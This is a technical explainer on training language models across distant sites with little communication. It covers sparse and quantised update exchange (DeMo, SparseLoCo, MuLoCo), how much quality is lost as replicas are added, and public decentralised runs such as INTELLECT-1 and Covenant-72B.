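When only some values are sent, the message must also include their positions, which can take more room than the values themselves. SparseLoCo, for example, divides the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters. If it sends 128 values from each block (3.1%) at 2 bits each, a compressed list of positions adds 6.6 bits per value, for a total of 8.6. This averages 0.27 bits per model parameter, 15 times less than sending every parameter at 4 bits.

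Sparsification on its own damages training. Douillard and colleagues tried several ways of dropping values from DiLoCo's outer gradients, and all were clearly worse than sending every value at 4 bits, with random dropping the worst. With plain top-k, small but steady changes to a parameter may never be sent.

Error feedback fixes this by saving what a site leaves out and adding it to the next round's changes. If $e$ is the saved remainder and $\Delta$ is the change since the last exchange, then in each round

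$$e \leftarrow \beta e + \Delta, \qquad \text{message} = \text{Top-}k(e), \qquad e \leftarrow e - \text{message}$$

where $\beta$, slightly below 1, makes old remainders fade. (Any rounding error stays in $e$ too.) Suppose a site can send one value per round and has two parameters, which change by 0.10 and 0.06 in the first round. It sends 0.10 and saves 0.06. If the next changes are 0.08 and 0.06 and nothing fades, the second parameter now has 0.12 waiting and goes first. Without error feedback, the site would have sent the first parameter both times.

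#### DeMo

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) keeps data parallelism's exchange at every step but makes the messages very small. Each site adds its gradients to a local momentum buffer, a running sum of recent gradients. It splits the buffer into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a mixture of wave patterns, using the same mathematics as JPEG image compression. It then sends the $k$ strongest patterns and subtracts them from the buffer. The rest stays in the buffer for later, so the momentum also provides the error feedback.

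A wave pattern covers the whole block, so one transmitted number adjusts all 4,096 parameters a little instead of changing one a lot. Choosing patterns gave better results than choosing individual parameters. Without the subtraction, the site kept choosing the same patterns, and training suffered.

With $k = 8$ and a 300-million-parameter model, each chip sent 7.5 megabytes per step, 85 times less than the 637 megabytes sent with data parallelism. With $k = 16$ and about a billion parameters, each chip sent 44 times less than with data parallelism. In both cases DeMo scored at least as well as AdamW on three tests. However, those AdamW runs used recommended learning rates, and when Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly in a shorter run, it beat DeMo for the same number of updates.

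DeMo's traffic is also high for a long-distance method because it sends a message at every step. At $k = 16$, each message holds about 0.37 bits per parameter. For the trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps, a site would need to upload at 37 Gbps, about nine times the 4 Gbps needed with 4-bit numbers and $H = 100$.

#### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo exchanges updates rarely and makes each one sparse. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) first tried adding top-k to ordinary DiLoCo. This worked poorly when the messages were very sparse, even with error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum kept pushing the model in the directions of the few large changes it had already received.

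They removed the outer momentum and used error feedback in its place. Both are fading sums of past outer gradients, but error feedback subtracts whatever the site has already sent. In a test with 512 million parameters, DiLoCo had a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it. When each site kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every exchange, the loss was 2.76 again, so a sum without its largest entries can still serve as momentum.

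SparseLoCo sends each chosen value in 2 bits. A site sorts the values into four bins, then sends each value's bin number and a short table of each bin's average. Two bits did as well as 32 in the researchers' tests, but with one bit the loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79.

They compared the methods on the same 512-million-parameter model, with 8 replicas and 10 billion tokens:

| Method | Message size | Exchanges | Total sent per replica | Loss |
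|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, $H = 15$, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, $H = 15$, 3.1% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism with about 900 times less outgoing traffic. Choosing and packing the values to send added 0.03% to the computation. Over links limited to 300 megabits per second, SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours sooner than DiLoCo did. On a mixture-of-experts model with 645 million parameters, it reached a loss of 2.741, compared with 2.739 for synchronous training and 2.803 for DiLoCo. That test is relevant to much larger models of the same type, such as DeepSeek-V3.

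The savings from rare exchanges and sparse messages don't simply multiply. The best share of values to send was 3.1% when sites exchanged every 15 steps and 25% when they exchanged every 100, probably because longer training between exchanges changes more of the model. Including the positions of the sent values, traffic was about 0.013 bits per parameter per step at $H = 100$, compared with 0.018 at $H = 15$. The longer interval saved only about a quarter of the traffic, while the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.82. However, the run had only 2,445 steps, so an interval of 100 left 24 exchanges. An interval of 100 might work better in a longer run.

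Sparse messages can reduce the data each site sends by much more than the data it receives. In an ordinary exchange, the sites can average their outer gradients, so each receives one result no bigger than what it sent. With top-k, every site chooses different parameters, and in the simplest implementation each site downloads every other site's message. Peng and colleagues report that one DeMo setting with 8 workers reduced outgoing data 128-fold but incoming data only 16-fold.

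Suppose 16 sites train the trillion-parameter model with SparseLoCo, exchanging 6.25% of the values every 50 steps. Each site would upload about 1 Gbps and download about 14 Gbps. Sending every value at 4 bits would take about 8 Gbps in each direction, so sparsification would cut uploads but increase downloads. That tradeoff suits home connections, where uploading is much slower than downloading. A data centre with equal upload and download speeds would gain little unless the sites merged overlapping values on the way, as Sarfi and colleagues suggest.

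### A different inner optimiser

MuLoCo, which Thérien and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces AdamW with the Muon optimiser for the inner steps. The update to a matrix of parameters usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon makes them roughly equal in strength. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), MuLoCo works better than DiLoCo with many replicas, tight limits on communication and large batches. Epoch AI describes MuLoCo as combining Muon and DiLoCo with quantisation and sparsification.

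*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* also introduces IsoLoCo, which evens out the outer update instead of the inner ones. With 8 replicas, MuLoCo and IsoLoCo each beat DiLoCo by more than about 2%, but combining them added little because they have largely the same effect.

Part of MuLoCo's advantage may come from the Muon optimizer itself. Peng and colleagues found that Muon also beat a well-tuned AdamW in ordinary data parallelism. A developer with one large site could switch to Muon too, so comparing MuLoCo with AdamW training doesn't isolate the performance lost by training at several sites.

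### Splitting the model between sites

All these methods require each site to hold the whole model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that this rules out contributors with only a few chips, who must instead divide the model among themselves. They usually do this with pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers at different sites. The sites then exchange activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next for each token, and the corresponding gradients on the way back. DiLoCo's method of waiting many steps between exchanges doesn't help here because this exchange has to happen at every step.

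*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) argues that traffic becomes easier to hide behind computation as models grow, because widening the layers adds computation faster than traffic. The paper calls this the square-cube law and reports that some larger models can already train at full speed over links of a few hundred megabits per second between devices. Splitting individual layers is much harder, and at 500 megabits per second it would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide.

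SWARM also assigns several machines to each group of layers and sends work to whichever is available, so one machine can drop out without stopping the run. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, puts the slowdown at about twofold for a model with 1.3 billion parameters over 200-megabit links. Long works at Pluralis, which builds decentralised training systems, so he has an interest in presenting the method favourably.

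Pluralis compresses activations, which is riskier than compressing gradients because an error at one layer affects every layer after it. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by restricting the activations during training so that a much shorter list of numbers describes them completely. The sender transmits this list, and the receiver reconstructs the activations from it. The researchers report up to 100 times less traffic, and say that models with billions of parameters learned as well over 80-megabit links as over 100-gigabit links in a data centre.

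*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) calls this compression method intrusive because it limits the values that parameters can take and needs a modified version of AdamW. The paper instead has the model learn to compress its activations as it trains. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a follow-up to Pluralis's work, considers pipeline training over the internet "well established" and cites a public run that used the original method. Toth and Oprisa (2026) propose a more radical approach in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. They train each block of layers towards its own target, but their tests of how well this learns use only small models.

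A large commercial site rarely needs any of this, because several thousand chips have ample memory for a whole replica. Douillard and colleagues count five full-size sets of numbers for each DiLoCo replica: the parameters, AdamW's two running averages, the shared parameters from the last exchange and the outer momentum. At 4 bytes per number, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 terabytes, the full memory of 250 80-gigabyte H100 chips, plus room for activations. Streaming DiLoCo can move most of the last two sets into the machines' ordinary memory, which lowers the minimum to about 150 chips. A single machine with eight H100s would run out of memory at about 32 billion parameters.

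Splitting the model between sites would also take more bandwidth than keeping a full replica at each. Suppose two sites each held half the layers of a trillion-parameter model with a hidden size of 16,384, and processed batches of 63 million tokens (DeepSeek-V3's batch size) in 10-second steps. At 16 bits per number, sending the activations would take 1.7 Tbps, and sending the gradients back would take the same. Even 100-fold compression would leave about 17 Gbps in each direction, roughly four times the 4 Gbps needed for full replicas with $H = 100$ and 4-bit numbers. Splitting the model makes sense mainly when a site is too small to hold it or to train a replica at a useful speed.

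### Which techniques work together

Researchers have tested several combinations, but only on models far smaller than frontier models. The table lists the largest tests that compare the final loss with that of another method. Losses cannot be compared across rows because the runs used different data.

| Combination | Parameters | Replicas | Final loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo: fragments, overlap, 4-bit numbers, $H = 100$ | 4 billion | 2 | 2.26 | 2.25, data parallelism |
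| SparseLoCo: top-k (6.25%), 2-bit numbers, error feedback, $H = 50$ | 2 billion | 16 | 2.36 | 2.34, data parallelism |
| SparseLoCo with fragments, $H = 15$ | 1 billion | 8 | 2.51 | 2.51, SparseLoCo without fragments |

Adding fragments to SparseLoCo cut its largest burst of traffic to a third without affecting the loss. Sarfi and colleagues also used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Because of the cost, they did not train a synchronous copy on the same data, so the run shows that the method works at that size but doesn't measure how much quality is lost compared with synchronous training.

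Epoch AI expects that developers could combine the techniques to train much larger models, but warns that many are untested at scale or together and that some will fail. Its example is INTELLECT-1, which used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers. Switching to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values would, in theory, allow a model 8 times larger over the same links. Larger models also need more training text, so the run could use about 64 times as much compute.

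That estimate leaves out the bits needed to show which values were sent. When a site sends a quarter of its values, each position takes at least 3.2 bits, so the message shrinks about 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold. By the same reasoning, the run could use about 20 times as much compute rather than 64 times.

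## How much is lost as more sites are added?

Rare exchanges and compression let distant sites join one training run over ordinary network links, but dividing a run among more sites usually makes the model slightly worse for the same total compute. The most systematic measurements come from Google's *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with both data parallelism and DiLoCo.

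### One budget for every method

Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. DiLoCo ran with 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas ($M$), which synchronised every 30 steps ($H = 30$). The total amount of training text stayed the same as replicas were added. With $M = 8$, each replica processed one eighth of every batch, so a higher loss results from dividing the work.

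The researchers searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method, model size and number of replicas, and for DiLoCo's best outer learning rate as well. If the best value lay at the edge of the range they had tried, they widened the range. Neither method therefore had the advantage of better settings. The table gives the final loss on held-out text under data parallelism, and how far above or below it DiLoCo finished with each number of replicas:

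| Parameters | Data parallelism (loss) | $M = 1$ | $M = 2$ | $M = 4$ | $M = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
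| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas mean a higher loss at almost every model size, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. With 8 replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With 2 replicas, it was 0.7% higher at the smaller size and 0.1% lower at the larger.

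The researchers trained 4-billion and 10-billion-parameter models to check whether the trend continued. They predicted good settings from the smaller models because tuning the larger ones would have taken too much compute. Two replicas again beat data parallelism. Four replicas were 0.3% behind at both sizes, the same gap as at 2.4 billion, so the penalty for four replicas had stopped shrinking. This may be because the settings were not tuned at the larger sizes.

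If the trend in the smaller models continued, the penalty would disappear. Charles and colleagues fitted curves of the form $L \approx A N^{-\alpha}$ to the losses, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For data parallelism $A$ is 18.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.0953, while for four replicas they are 19.8 and 0.0992. The four-replica curve starts higher but falls faster, and crosses the data-parallel curve at about 4 billion parameters. The eight-replica curve crosses it at about 10 billion. But when tested at 10 billion parameters, four replicas still had a higher loss than data parallelism. The data-parallel curve also predicts a loss of about 2.02 at that size, 3% below the measured 2.09. That error is about ten times the difference between the methods, so the curves can't show whether a frontier model would lose anything.

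### A stricter baseline

Even a single DiLoCo replica ($M = 1$) beat data parallelism at every model size because of its outer momentum. One large site could use that momentum too, so the penalty for splitting a run is the difference from $M = 1$. At 2.4 billion parameters, two replicas were 0.3% worse than one, though 0.1% better than data parallelism. Eight replicas were 1.5% worse than one and 1.1% worse than data parallelism. At 10 billion parameters, one and two replicas reached the same loss.

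The original DiLoCo experiment looked more favourable partly because its synchronous run had an ill-suited learning rate and no outer momentum. Charles and colleagues fixed the learning rate problem by tuning both methods, and comparing with $M = 1$ removes the difference in momentum. Each replica added in the 2023 test also brought its own full batch, so the test is informative about what extra chips can add, but it doesn't measure how much is lost when a fixed amount of compute is split across several sites.

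In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined why more is lost as replicas are added. They took a 416-million-parameter model partway through ordinary training and continued for 30 steps, dividing the same total batch among 2, 4, 8 or 16 replicas. They compared each outer gradient with the change a single replica would have made. With AdamW as the inner optimiser, the two pointed in increasingly different directions as replicas were added. A smaller share of the batch makes each replica's gradient noisier, so the replicas probably drift further apart and averaging cancels part of their progress.

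With the Muon optimiser, the replicas' directions stayed closer together. AdamW's steps varied widely in size between replicas, so a few large steps could dominate the average, whereas Muon's steps were nearly equal in size. Thérien and colleagues accordingly found that the penalty for adding replicas grew more slowly with Muon, even when they compared each version of DiLoCo with data parallelism using the same optimiser.

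### From loss to compute

A loss gap of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run takes $C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$ FLOP, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute. Substituting this into the curve for data parallelism gives

$$L \propto N^{-0.095} \propto C^{-0.048}$$

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and lowering it by 1% takes about 23% more compute.

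The extra-compute factor, $k$, is how many times more compute a multi-site run needs to match the quality of a single-site run. Rounding the exponent to 0.05 gives a simple rule:

$$k \approx \left(\frac{L_{\text{multi-site}}}{L_{\text{single-site}}}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{multi-site}}}{L_{\text{single-site}}}\right)^{20}$$

With eight replicas, the factor relative to data parallelism is 2.2 at 35 million parameters, 1.5 at 335 million and 1.2 at 2.4 billion. The last figure rises to 1.3 if the baseline is $M = 1$ instead.

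Epoch AI reads the same results as a factor of 1.5 for eight nodes, which is close to the middle of this range. Its essay then extends the figure "naively" to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of about 6. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5:

$$k(M) = 1.5^{\log_8 M} \approx M^{0.195}$$

Here $\log_8 M$ is the number of eightfold increases needed to get from one site to $M$. For ten sites it is 1.11, and $1.5^{1.11} \approx 1.57$. The last column below is $1/k$, the share of the sites' compute that a single-site run would have needed for the same quality:

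| Sites | Extra-compute factor | Useful share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 17% |

By this formula, ten equal sites achieve as much as 6.4 sites' worth of chips in one place, and a hundred achieve as much as 41. The losses are substantial, but adding sites always increases total output.

### How far the formula can be trusted

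For large models and few sites, the formula probably overstates the penalty. It gives 1.31 for four replicas, but the figure in the 10-billion-parameter test was closer to 1.1. (Going from 4 to 10 billion parameters took 6.25 times the compute and lowered the training loss of data parallelism by 6%. At that rate, the four-replica gap is equivalent to 9% more compute, or 15% when measured against $M = 1$.) Frontier models are far larger than 10 billion parameters, so their penalty could be smaller still, but the trend for four replicas has stalled, which is a reason not to count on it.

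For many sites, the error may run the other way. The formula implies that each doubling of the number of replicas adds about 0.7% to the loss. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* tests this directly on small models, with up to 128 replicas sharing a fixed amount of compute. It also tests IsoLoCo, the variant that evens out the outer update. These are the losses relative to data parallelism, with $H = 30$:

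| Method and model size | 8 replicas | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 178 million | +2.4% | +4.3% | +6.8% | +10.9% | +16.5% |
| IsoLoCo, 178 million | +0.3% | +1.7% | +3.9% | +6.3% | +9.7% |
| DiLoCo, 512 million | +1.6% | +2.8% | +5.1% | +8.7% | not tested |
| IsoLoCo, 512 million | −0.9% | −0.2% | +1.6% | +3.2% | not tested |

DiLoCo's loss rises more with each doubling of the number of replicas. At 178 million parameters, going from 8 to 16 replicas raised the loss by 1.9%, and going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5%. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model finished at a loss of 2.863, while data parallelism reached 2.881 with the 178-million-parameter model, using about an eighth of the compute. The extra-compute factor for 64 replicas was therefore about 7, whereas the formula gives 2.25.

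IsoLoCo reduced the factor for the same case to about 2. However, it also improved training with a single replica, and the factor was about 3 against that stricter baseline. Better methods can recover much of the loss, but a developer with one site would also get some of the improvement.

The test also put large numbers of replicas at an unusual disadvantage, because the total batch for the 178-million-parameter model stayed at about 524,000 tokens. Each of 128 replicas therefore had just 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens would give each of 128 replicas about 490,000. With batches that large, a frontier run's penalty at 100 sites might be closer to the formula's 2.5 than the small models suggest, but there is no direct evidence either way.

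Longer synchronisation intervals raise the loss further, which the formula doesn't capture because it comes from runs with $H = 30$. In the same tests, eight replicas of the 178-million model had a loss 0.9% higher at $H = 120$ than at $H = 30$, and 2.0% higher at $H = 240$. By the rule above, those gaps equal factors of about 1.2 and 1.5. Sites that exchange rarely because their lines are slow would face this penalty in addition to the one from dividing the run. Charles and colleagues tried intervals up to 300 and found that longer ones did less harm to larger models, so the penalty for a frontier model should be smaller.

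For ten sites, 1.6 is a reasonable planning figure and possibly a pessimistic one. The 2.5 figure for a hundred sites is much less well supported, because it extrapolates from measurements at eight replicas to more than ten times as many.

### Batch size and the number of useful sites

Every site needs its own share of each batch, so the batch size limits how many sites can usefully join. Larger batches stop paying off at the critical batch size, which *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines broadly as the largest batch at which doubling the batch still almost halves the number of steps. If a run needs $S$ steps with batches of $B$ tokens to reach some loss, it uses

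$$T = B \times S$$

tokens in all. Below the critical size, $T$ hardly changes as $B$ grows, so a developer can use more chips and finish sooner with the same compute. Above it, $S$ falls too slowly and $T$ rises. The developer still saves some time, but spends extra compute to do so.

DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data parallelism does, and the best size grows with the number of replicas. Charles and colleagues fitted this rule for the total batch:

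$$B_{\text{best}} \propto N^{0.47} M^{0.34}$$

Doubling the number of replicas raises the best total batch size by 27%, but twice as many sites share it, so each site's portion falls by 37%. For 100 replicas, the rule gives a total batch size 4.8 times as large as for one, so each replica gets about a twentieth of the single-replica batch.

When each site's portion of the batch is small, a site with thousands of chips may have too little text per step to keep them all busy. If the site does finish its portion faster, the 30 steps between exchanges take less time, so it has to exchange updates more often and needs a faster line. The organiser could restore each site's portion by enlarging the total batch, but beyond the critical size the extra text improves the model only a little. Past some number of sites, the run can't make good use of the chips that another site adds.

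Larger models raise that number. When a model and its training text both grow tenfold, the best total batch grows about threefold under the rule, compared with less than twofold under the corresponding rule for data parallelism. Thérien and colleagues cite research that ties the critical batch size mainly to the amount of training text. Charles and colleagues always increased text and parameters together, so their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

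DiLoCo also tolerates larger-than-ideal batches better than data parallelism does. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size badly hurt data parallelism but barely affected DiLoCo with one replica. With large enough batches, even DiLoCo with eight replicas beat data parallelism. The earlier table leaves out this advantage because it compares each method at its own best batch size. A developer using very large batches to train quickly on many chips might therefore lose less from using several sites than the table shows.

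Muon extends the limit further. Thérien and colleagues tested MuLoCo, their Muon-based version of DiLoCo, and found that its critical batch size at 3.1 billion parameters was two to four times DiLoCo's. They counted a batch size as below critical if its final loss was within 1% of the best at any batch size. In a test at 15 billion parameters, single-replica MuLoCo matched the best of the other methods while using batches of 16 million tokens, 4 to 16 times larger than theirs.

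### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Developers often train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter (INTELLECT-1 used 100), because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Charles and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 4 and 16 times as much text and up to four replicas. They did not retune the settings, but the differences between methods stayed about the same.

Thérien and colleagues ran the largest test with many replicas, training a 15-billion-parameter model. With 16 replicas, MuLoCo nearly matched its single-replica result, and it equalled data parallelism with AdamW on a set of language benchmarks. They had tuned only models of up to 3.1 billion parameters and predicted the settings for this one. This is the best evidence so far that a moderate number of sites can train a larger model with little loss, though matching AdamW is easier than matching Muon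 at a single site.

All these models are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models pose an extra problem for separate sites. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few subnetworks, called experts, and a training penalty discourages it from using some experts much more than others. Between exchanges, each DiLoCo site can balance only its own tokens, so the experts could in principle end up unevenly loaded across the whole run.

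*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo whose replicas don't wait for one another. With eight replicas, mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters got results comparable to data parallelism. The smaller model averaged 67.9 on text tests, against 68.4 for data parallelism, and 55.1 on image tests, against 54.9. The paper calls the mixture-of-experts results potentially surprising, because the replicas balanced their experts only locally. Dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters also showed no clear deficit.

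These results are encouraging, but average test scores are an imprecise measure. Individual scores moved by several points in either direction between runs, and that noise could easily hide a loss gap equivalent to 20% more compute. The team also reports that its method did not hinder later fine-tuning, which was the concern raised by the small nanochat experiment.

The largest of these comparisons, a 5-billion-parameter dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens, used about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The larger mixture-of-experts model used about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than a fifth as much as the dense model. The tests with more than 16 replicas used models of at most 512 million parameters, and no test combined more than 16 replicas with heavy compression and a mixture-of-experts model of frontier size. Measuring the extra-compute factor directly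 for that combination would require training such a model at least twice, once at a single site and once across many.

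## What have public decentralised runs achieved?

Several start-ups have trained language models with billions of parameters over the public internet, on machines with many different owners. Covenant-72B, the largest such model known to be finished, took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The public runs tested low-communication training under conditions that most experiments omit, such as unreliable connections and contributors who leave without notice. They are weaker evidence on model quality, because few were compared with an equivalent run at a single site.

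### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 between 10 October and 22 November 2024, on 1 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) states that 30 companies and individuals lent machines in five countries on three continents. At most 14 servers, each with eight H100 chips, worked at once, for a total of 112 chips in up to eight data centres.

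Each node held one replica, split over its eight chips. The nodes ran DiLoCo with $H = 100$ and sent outer gradients at 8 bits per number. This cut traffic by a factor of $100 \times 4 = 400$ compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step.

A hundred inner steps took 38 minutes. When all the nodes were in the United States, the exchange that followed took a median of 103 seconds, so the chips spent 96% of their time computing. With some nodes in Europe, the median rose to 382 seconds and the share of time spent computing fell to 86%. With some in Asia too, the figures were 469 seconds and 83%. Utilisation, measured against peak speed, was 43% without any exchanges, 41% with all the nodes in the United States, 37% with some in Europe, and 36% with some in Asia too.

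Lines between the nodes carried 500 megabits per second (Mbps) to 4 gigabits per second (Gbps). The nodes passed data around a ring, so each one sent and received almost two full sets of numbers, about 150 gigabits. Transferring that much in 469 seconds takes an average of 320 Mbps, and the time for the United States implies about 1.4 Gbps. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, and fast lines sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, so software kept measuring the lines and reordering the nodes to avoid the worst ones. Even so, some global exchanges took twice the median time.

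The run began with 4 nodes and grew to 14. At the utilisation they reached, 14 nodes could have finished the job in about three weeks. It took six weeks, so on average only about seven nodes can have been working.

A new node first had to copy the current model and AdamW's running averages from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. When the other nodes kept training during the copy, the new node's loss jumped slightly in its first steps. The team instead paused the whole run whenever a node joined, which lost little time because new nodes joined only every few days.

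Departures needed a quicker response, so every node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that had been silent for six seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the rest tried again without it. Single departures caused little trouble, but when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared together, training became less stable and the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

### How good was the model?

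Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* claims "comparable performance" to ordinary data parallelism. The company did not train a synchronous copy to test this, so the evidence comes from comparisons with other developers' models.

Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, both from 2023, were trained on 1 trillion tokens, like INTELLECT-1. LLaMA-7B used about a third less compute than INTELLECT-1. It scored lower on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test (35.1% against 37.5%), and slightly lower on a school science test, but higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short passage continues (78% against 72%). LLaMA-13B used 30% more compute than INTELLECT-1 and scored higher on all three tests, with 46.9% on MMLU.

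INTELLECT-1 thus did about as well as a centrally trained model of its size from the year before. Its developers had better training text, including a large collection filtered for educational value, so the decentralised method could have lowered the model's performance without this showing in the results. Epoch AI's comparison is more favourable. It scores INTELLECT-1 at about 98 on its combined index of capabilities, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute, though its developers specialised it for programming.

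Later training for conversation raised the MMLU score to 49.9%. That training used outputs from Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model that Meta had trained centrally, so the higher score isn't evidence about decentralised pretraining.

### Larger models

Nous Research set out to train a model four times larger, Consilience 40B, with contributors it had approved. It used DeMo, which sends very small messages at every step. It is unclear whether the company finished the run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) still called it "ongoing" in March, although Epoch AI had listed it among successful runs three months earlier.

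Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first Consilience run, after 1.2 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ formula, training had used about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1, yet the checkpoint scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests. On MMLU it got 24.2%, no better than guessing. The developers may not yet have lowered the learning rate, a step near the end of training that usually improves a model. Without a finished model, it is hard to tell how much of the weak result was due to the method.

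Covenant AI finished a larger model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The run used SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes, with $H = 30$. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a newer and faster type than the H100, could join. The Bittensor blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, handled coordination and rewards. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The organisers allowed up to 20 per round, and an average of 16.9 took part, which would mean about 135 chips if each brought the minimum.

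Because anyone could take part, the organisers had to detect useless or dishonest work. Software called a validator applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether the loss fell on small batches of text. An update that reduced the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender got a negative score, because the sender had probably copied someone else's work. The software also rescaled the updates so that one abnormally large update couldn't dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted about 17.

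Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Their speed was roughly a quarter of the B200's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, based on the 11.8 million tokens each participant processed per round.

The reported line speeds are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. Lidin and colleagues assume limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. With their compression settings, one participant's message is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading the messages of 19 others at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. To finish in 70 seconds, a participant would need to download at more than 4 Gbps. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip instead of each machine, or the actual lines were faster. A 500 Mbps line could still support such a run if the chips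 kept training during the exchange, as in Streaming DiLoCo, because the average download rate over a whole round is only about 240 Mbps.

Fewer outside contributors joined than the organisers had planned for, so reaching the target number of tokens took more steps, and the team had to hold the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. Late in the run the loss stopped improving, and the team reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

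Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU. Two centrally trained models of similar size, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2, scored 65.6% and 65.5%. LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.8 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and did better on five of the seven tests, while K2 used about 15% more and did better on four. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different training text and methods, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of decentralisation. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and centralised training has since become much more compute-efficient. Still, a large loss of quality would probably have shown up in these scores, and none did.

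### Consumer graphics cards

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B required servers that few people own. Pluralis, the company behind the subspace method for compressing traffic between layers, wanted to use consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's public run of 14 May to 23 June 2026, which trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The run took $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1, so its main advance was the kind of hardware it could use.

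Pluralis divided the model's layers into seven stages because a consumer card can't hold the whole model, and put several copies of each stage on different machines. Every 20 steps, the copies of a stage averaged a random 5% of their parameters while training continued. In Node0, an earlier Pluralis run, the copies exchanged gradients at every step, and waiting for those exchanges became the main bottleneck.

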